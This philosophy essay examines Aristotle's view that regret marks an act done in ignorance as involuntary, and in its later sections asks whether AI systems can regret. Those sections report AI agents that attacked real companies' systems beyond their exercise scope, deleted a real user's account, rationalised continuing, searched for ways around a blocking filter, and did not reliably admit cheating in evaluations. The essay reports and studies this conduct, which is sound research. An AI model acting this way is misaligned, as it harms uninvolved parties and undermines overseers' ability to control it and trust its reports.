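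But if regret is a sign of good character, it is an unreliable one. According to the publisher's description quoted in *Pg. 99* (2022), Warren's book finds that Plato, Aristotle and the Stoics all thought regret characteristic of neither the fully virtuous nor the wholly irredeemable. Aristotle thinks regret is typical of weak-willed people, who keep doing what they have decided not to do, and that it makes them curable. He says in Book IX that the good man has practically nothing to regret. Taken strictly, this would mean that a perfectly good son who killed his father by mistake would not regret it, and so did not kill him involuntarily, which cannot be what Aristotle means. Presumably he means that the good man does not go back on his choices, which he need not do when he learns that he was wrong about who was in the house.

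Character also explains more about the sons than about their acts. That may be less of a fault than it seems, because Aristotle himself moves between acts and agents. He begins by saying which acts are involuntary, but when he introduces the third class, he calls the person who regrets the act "an involuntary agent" and says the one who does not should have a different name. It is easier to accept that a man's later feelings help decide what we call him than that they decide what we call an act he has already done.

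### Late regret and false regret

A son might die that same night, before anyone can tell him whom he has killed. He never feels regret, so on the most literal reading he did not kill his father involuntarily. But he also differs from the pleased son, who learned the truth and felt no vexation. If regret is only a sign of having been unwilling, the case is not a problem. The vegetarian ate meat against her will even if she never hears about the stock, and the dead son killed against his will if he loved his father, which people would have to judge from his earlier behavior. Those who think that being unwilling involves pain could say it is enough that he would have been pained on learning the truth. This brings Aristotle closer to Yi, though Yi asks what the son would have done rather than what he would have felt.

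Another son is miserable, but only because the police don't believe his story about a burglar. He thinks "if only I had done otherwise", so Grgić's formula does not by itself distinguish him from the appalled son. But he is upset about the prospect of prison. Aristotle speaks of vexation at the action, which this man doesn't feel, so his act is "not voluntary" rather than "involuntary". Other people may find this hard to tell, since he will probably weep in court and talk about his father. Hall says only that a person "seems" to repent, and treats this as evidence that may mislead.

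A third son is pleased at first, but thirty years later, when he has children of his own, he begins to grieve for the man he killed. If regret made an act involuntary whenever it came, his act would have been not voluntary for thirty years and then become involuntary, which is hard to believe. Grgić's account of regret suggests why this is wrong. A person who regrets something looks back on it with the knowledge and values he has now, as an engineer of fifty may wish he had become a musician. His regret is therefore good evidence of what he wanted at the time only if his values have stayed much the same. The third son's grief shows that he has changed and would be unwilling to do such a thing now, but not that he was unwilling when he did it.

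By the same reasoning, a son who is appalled on the night he unknowingly kills his father, but decides years later that the death was for the best, still killed him involuntarily. So the regret that counts seems to be what a person feels, or would feel, on learning the truth while he is still much the same man as when he acted. Aristotle does not say this, but it fits his examples and makes sense of his remark about the moment of action. On this reading, regret matters less than his wording suggests, because the act is involuntary due to the man's aversion to it when he did it.

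### What the pleased son is to blame for

People blame voluntary acts and pardon involuntary ones, so Aristotle's account seems to leave them with no response to the pleased son. Anton finds this unsatisfactory. In her example, Terry, who dislikes children, is driving when a child runs out from between parked cars. His car kills the child, whom he could not have seen or expected. When he realises what has happened, he is slightly amused and thinks he has done the world a favour.

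Anton does not blame Terry for killing the child, because he did not know he was doing it and could not have aimed at it. She blames him for his amusement, which she treats as separate behaviour. She writes that it "almost suggests a retroactive consent". But consenting to a death afterwards is not the same as choosing it, just as hoping for a tornado is not the same as causing one. She also thinks blame should be able to improve the person blamed. Blaming Terry for the accident could not stop him from having another like it, but blaming him for his reaction might make him think again about children and their right to live.

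Terry might reply that he cannot help what he finds funny. Anton answers that his amusement is impulsive rather than compulsive. It comes from him and goes against nothing in him, so it is not involuntary. That standard may be too broad, since it would make nearly every feeling voluntary, as she partly acknowledges in a footnote. Aristotle gives a more modest answer in Book II: people blame a man for being angry in a certain way, not simply for being angry. We can likewise blame Terry for being the kind of man who is amused by a child's death without supposing that he chose to be amused. Anton adds that if he had kept his amusement to himself, he would still have deserved blame, though nobody would have been justified in blaming him.

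On this view, the pleased son is to blame for being glad that he killed his father, but not for the killing itself. He may also be to blame for refusing to accept that he has something to answer for, which Witt thinks even an innocent person must accept. He has an excuse, but other people will be reluctant to give him the pity that sometimes goes with one, because he is enjoying himself. Grgić (2026) says that a proper appeal to ignorance seems at first to require the right state of mind in the observers as well as in the agent. He also thinks ignorance can excuse many acts that are not fully involuntary. If the son's act is one of these, the regret condition determines whether people should pity him, but not whether he is guilty of the killing.

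Feeling no regret is not always a fault. Anton imagines going out to fetch her mail and unknowingly saving a nest of baby birds by startling a cat that was about to attack it. She deserves no praise, because she did not mean to save the birds, but she does not deserve blame for being pleased that she did.

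## Whether an AI system can regret what it did

When the appalled son learns whom he has killed, he realizes that he struck the blow, feels pain over it, and will probably never again hit someone in the dark without calling out first. In a person, the knowledge, the recognition of responsibility, the pain and the change in behavior usually come together, so nobody has to ask which of them makes up regret. A language model may have some of them without the others, and the evidence is different for each.

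### Learning the truth

A model can learn during a task that it was wrong, as the research model did when it recognised a real company's name and stopped its attack. But a model usually keeps nothing from one session to the next unless software saves notes for it, so it has to learn the truth before the session ends. At least two of the agents in Anthropic's incidents never did, like the son who dies on the night he kills his father, before anyone can tell him. Mythos 5's session timed out while it was preparing another malicious package. The early version of Opus 4.6 used up its text allowance in January 2026, and Anthropic did not discover what it had done until August.

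Unlike the dead son, they can in a sense come back, because Anthropic could reload their saved records and question them. But each answer comes from a separate copy, so a copy that admits to doing wrong passes nothing on to the next one.

A model may also be told the truth and not accept it. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 why it was continuing, it withdrew its admissions of possible harm more often than not. It was also slightly less likely to acknowledge possible harm just after a dangerous action (13%) than after other actions (17%). Unlike the pleased son, who accepts the truth and doesn't mind it, a man who is told he has killed his father and replies that the body is a dummy has not yet accepted anything he could regret.

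The research model was more receptive. The researchers told it that it had treated signs of a simulation as decisive and explained away signs of reality, and asked whether that was biased. It conceded at least part of the charge in every answer and all of it in 60%. In 28%, it also concluded that the internet was real. In one answer, it said it would correct the notes it was keeping for itself, so the correction might have lasted beyond its current context. In another, it admitted to motivated reasoning in at least two places but defended its handling of a security certificate. A partial concession like this is slightly more convincing than a full one, since a model that simply agreed with its accuser would have conceded everything. But in the 72% of answers where it did not conclude that the internet was real, it admitted to bad reasoning and not to harming anyone.

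### Recognising the act as one's own

Opus 4.7 came closer to regret, at least in words. In one exchange, it put the chance that it was authorised at 95%. The researchers then asked who exactly had authorised it, and whether the authorisation covered a real company's live system. Opus 4.7 answered that it did not, and that it should have stopped as soon as it realised it had reached one. It listed things it should not have done, including running a command that had probably deleted a real user's account, and it stopped looking for the flag. "I should have stopped" is very close to "if only I had done otherwise", which Grgić considers the central thought in regret.

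It is less clear whose act Opus 4.7 was regretting. Four runs of the exercise ended in an attack on the same company, and during the attack the model found accounts that Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left behind. If the agent is the instance, each of the four can regret only its own break-in. If the agent is the model, all four break-ins belong to one agent, and an instance started tomorrow should perhaps regret them too when it reads about them in the news, which seems wrong. Suppose one of two twins with the same upbringing kills their father by mistake. The other may be horrified, and may suspect he would have done the same, but he cannot regret having done it.

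Aristotle's excuse seems to fit the instance better than the model, because it depends on what the agent knew about a single act, and instances of one model have different information. The model is the better candidate for having a character, since the tendency that led all four runs to the same company presumably lies in the parameters they share. The question doesn't arise for a human being, because the person who acts is also the one whose character the act reveals.

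Reloading a record makes it harder to tell whether an AI system can regret what it did. The copy that answers has the same parameters and text as the instance that attacked, so readers naturally take its "I" to mean the attacker, but researchers can also load a record that a different model wrote. Anthropic gave the newer models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 the records of the three main incidents and asked them about bias straight after a harmful step. Both admitted it in nearly every answer, whereas Mythos 5 admitted it in only about 23% of answers about its own record. The newer models' admissions show that they can recognise the fault, but can't be regret for their own acts, because these models had not attacked anyone. Anthropic also warns that a model may answer differently about what it did itself.

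A model may use more than the text to judge whether it meant an earlier output. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026), at Anthropic, recorded the internal activity that goes with a concept and then added that pattern to a model's activity as it worked. In one experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" as Claude Opus 4.1's reply, where it made no sense. In its next turn, the model called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activity before the inserted word, the model accepted the word as intentional. It therefore seems to check what it had been about to write as well as what the text contains.

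This is a modest way of recognising an act as one's own, and it can fail, since the model accepted a word it had never chosen. People, too, sometimes become convinced that they did things they did not do. Recognising a single odd word is also very different from recognising an attack that runs to hundreds of steps. But the experiment suggests a way to test newer models. A model rereading its own record should repeat much of the internal activity that produced it, while a different model reading that record would often have been about to write something else. If Opus 5 could use this difference to tell that it had not written Mythos 5's record, its admissions about its own acts would be more credible.

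### Pain

Aristotle says that an involuntary act must be painful, and pain is the part of regret for which there is the least evidence in machines. In *On the Soul*, he says that one person might define anger as a desire to return pain for pain, and another as a boiling of the blood around the heart. Modern philosophers disagree in a similar way about whether an AI system could feel anything.

Some think a state is pain because of what it does. On this view, the pain of regret is whatever keeps a person's mind on what he did, makes him wish he hadn't done it and discourages him from doing it again. A computer could in principle have a state that does all this, though whether any present model has one is an open question. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller take this approach to belief. The approach is less persuasive for pain, because it seems a state could do all these things without hurting. Defenders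 can reply that nerve cells also seem only to pass signals to one another, yet people feel pain.

Others think feeling depends on a living body. Pain evolved in creatures that can be hurt and have to keep themselves alive, and a language model has no body to protect. It learned to write about remorse from people who had felt it, so it might write a moving apology whether or not it felt anything. But this doesn't show that the model feels nothing, and those who hold this view still have to explain what a living body contributes that a machine could not have.

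A model's statements about its feelings, including denials that it has any, are little help to either side. A model trained on human writing can describe pain convincingly, and its developer can train it to deny feeling any.

Lindsey tries to do better by setting conditions for a model's report about itself to count as introspection. The report must be accurate, and it must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report. The model must not have inferred the state from its own earlier output. It must also have registered that it was in the state before describing it, which Lindsey could test only indirectly. In the main experiment, Lindsey told models that a researcher might plant "thoughts" in their activity and asked whether they noticed any. With the best settings, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 noticed and named the planted concept about 20% of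 the time. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Lindsey could confirm that a model had detected a planted thought and correctly identified its subject. But when Opus 4.1 added that one such thought was "overly intense", Lindsey could not verify this and thinks the model may have been embellishing. A report of pain would consist almost entirely of unverifiable remarks like that one. Lindsey leaves open whether models have subjective experience, and even a perfect score on this test would not settle the question.

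### Apology as trained output

A sceptic might say that Opus 4.7 wrote "I should have stopped" only because of its training. Apologies often follow accusations in the text that models are trained on, and developers may reward contrite answers over defiant ones. On this view, the apology is not evidence that the model regrets what it did.

The origin of the habit doesn't settle the matter, because parents also teach children to say sorry long before the children mean it. It matters more whether the apology depends on what the speaker has done. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses a test like Lindsey's, with a prompt stating that half the trials are controls in which nobody plants a thought. These controls would expose a model that claimed to notice a thought every time. Researchers could test apologies in the same way by accusing some agents that had done nothing wrong. If the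 innocent agents apologised as often as the guilty ones, the apologies would not be evidence of regret. Opus 4.7's concessions especially need a control like this, because it made them in every sample and in reply to a leading question.

Models do not apologise for everything, so their training has not made apology automatic. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the UK AI Security Institute tested sometimes cheated in the institute's hacking exercises, for instance by attacking systems that were not the target. When researchers asked about the cheating, the models did not consistently admit it, and they called it wrong less than half the time. Sometimes they described the action but said it was allowed, perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules.

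A developer can also train a model to confess, and the confession may still be informative. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) taught AI agents to call a reporting tool whenever they covertly misbehaved. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1, successful attacks that went undetected fell from 56% to 6%. In training, the agents were instructed to misbehave, but they later also reported misbehaviour that nobody had asked for. Such a confession is good evidence that the agent did what it reports, but not that it regrets it, because an agent that carries out an attack and reports it has done what it was trained to do.

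The sceptic is therefore right that an apology is poor evidence of feeling, but wrong if he means that a model's statements about its own conduct can never be informative. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest a further reason for caution, which is that Mythos 5's training in good behaviour may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. That would explain why its answers about the attack were so much better than its conduct. If they are right, a model could learn to answer questions as a decent person would without learning to act that way.

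### Changed conduct

Regret usually affects what a person does next, and researchers can measure this without knowing whether a model feels anything. The research model does badly on this measure because it nearly always continued its task after answering that it would not knowingly attack a real target. In 10 of the 210 answers where it continued, Anthropic's tool for translating internal activity into sentences produced consistent descriptions of rationalising. The tool did not reliably produce such descriptions in the answers where the model accepted that its targets were real and stopped.

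Opus 5's actions differ more from its words. When the researchers questioned it just after the research model began attacking its target's neighbours, it nearly always admitted that the record showed bias. But when they gave it the same record up to just before that point and let it take the next turn, it nearly always went ahead. Evidently it could see what was wrong with the step when asked, but when acting it either didn't raise the objection or didn't raise it strongly enough to stop.

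This doesn't prove that it could not regret the step, since Aristotle thinks weak-willed people regret what they do and then do it again. Researchers could test whether an admission makes any difference by getting an agent to concede that it had done wrong, letting it work for many more steps without orders, and comparing it with copies that nobody had confronted. Anthropic ran a related test with a filter that blocks dangerous actions. In a small number of replays, Opus 4.7 generally gave up attacking the real company after a block, while Mythos 5 often looked for a way round it. But this test shows how an agent responds to being stopped, which may differ from how it responds to learning what it has done.

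The change would also have to last. The reminder of scope that stopped Mythos 5 had much less effect after the model had worked for a few more steps, and the model's own resolutions might fade as quickly. Järviniemi and colleagues found cases in which a model reasoned about the harm it might do, stopped planning an attack on one party, and later attacked the software project's maintainer anyway.

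Any lasting change between sessions has to come from people. Anthropic has added tests for this kind of behaviour to its pre-release checks, and its newer models held back more often than the original ones in most of its replays. A developer could also save an account of an incident where later instances would read it. Such measures may improve a model's behaviour as regret improves a person's. But retraining a model is much like a doctor curing a man's violent temper while he sleeps. The man would stop hitting people without having regretted anything. Saved notes are closer to a diary, though the instance that reads them is not the one that did the harm.

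### If machines cannot regret

If machines feel no pain and so cannot regret anything, then on the most literal reading of Aristotle, whatever they do from ignorance is "not voluntary" rather than involuntary. Opus 4.7's attack on the company would be in the same class as the killing by the son who was pleased that he had killed his father.

The two cases differ because the pleased son could have been appalled. His lack of regret therefore reveals something about him, but it would reveal nothing about a being that cannot feel regret, just as we don't call a stone blind for being unable to see. Aristotle might say that his distinction between the involuntary and the "not voluntary" applies only to beings capable of regret, but then he would have no word for a machine's mistakes. He would have the same difficulty with animals. A dog that bites its owner in the dark presumably acts from ignorance.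 If dogs cannot regret, the bite is not involuntary, even if the dog lets go as soon as it recognizes his smell.

Those who drop the regret condition don't need to decide whether an AI system can regret what it did. For Hall, a machine that could have known the facts and acted from ignorance acted involuntarily, whatever it felt later. Yi asks what the agent would have done had it known the facts, and rerunning the system with those facts supplied would answer this as well as anything can.

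If regret is only a sign that the act went against the agent's will, as Grgić and Anton suggest, a machine might act involuntarily and never be sorry. We would then need other evidence that the act went against its will. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, and the research model readily gave up when the researchers offered it a way out. Both look reluctant to go on, though the task could equally have become impossible. Mythos 5's early remark that publishing its software in the real library would not be okay is better evidence, because it was about the act itself. But Mythos 5 soon found a reason to go ahead, and someone who thinks that only a being with feelings can have a will won't accept any of these examples as evidence of one.

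The result applies most widely if pain is part of being unwilling, because a machine without pain could then never be unwilling, even when forced. If a man seized a robot's arm and hit a bystander with it, the robot would not have acted involuntarily. This hardly matters with force, because the blow was the man's act and the robot needs no excuse. It matters more with ignorance, at least if Witt is right that what an agent does by mistake still originates in the agent.

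If regret matters because it reveals character, a machine's lack of regret would count against it only if that lack showed indifference to the harm. Anton blames Terry for being amused by the child's death. A model that feels nothing is not amused, but it can still respond badly. Mythos 5 lowered its estimate of the harm when someone asked why it was continuing, and people can reasonably hold that against the model, or against its training, without knowing whether it feels anything.

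The difference between "not voluntary" and involuntary mistakes may also matter less for pardon than Aristotle's wording suggests. If Grgić is right that ignorance can excuse acts that are not fully involuntary, a machine that cannot regret could still have an excuse for what it did from ignorance. It would have no claim to the pity people sometimes feel for the appalled son, but they pity him for his suffering.
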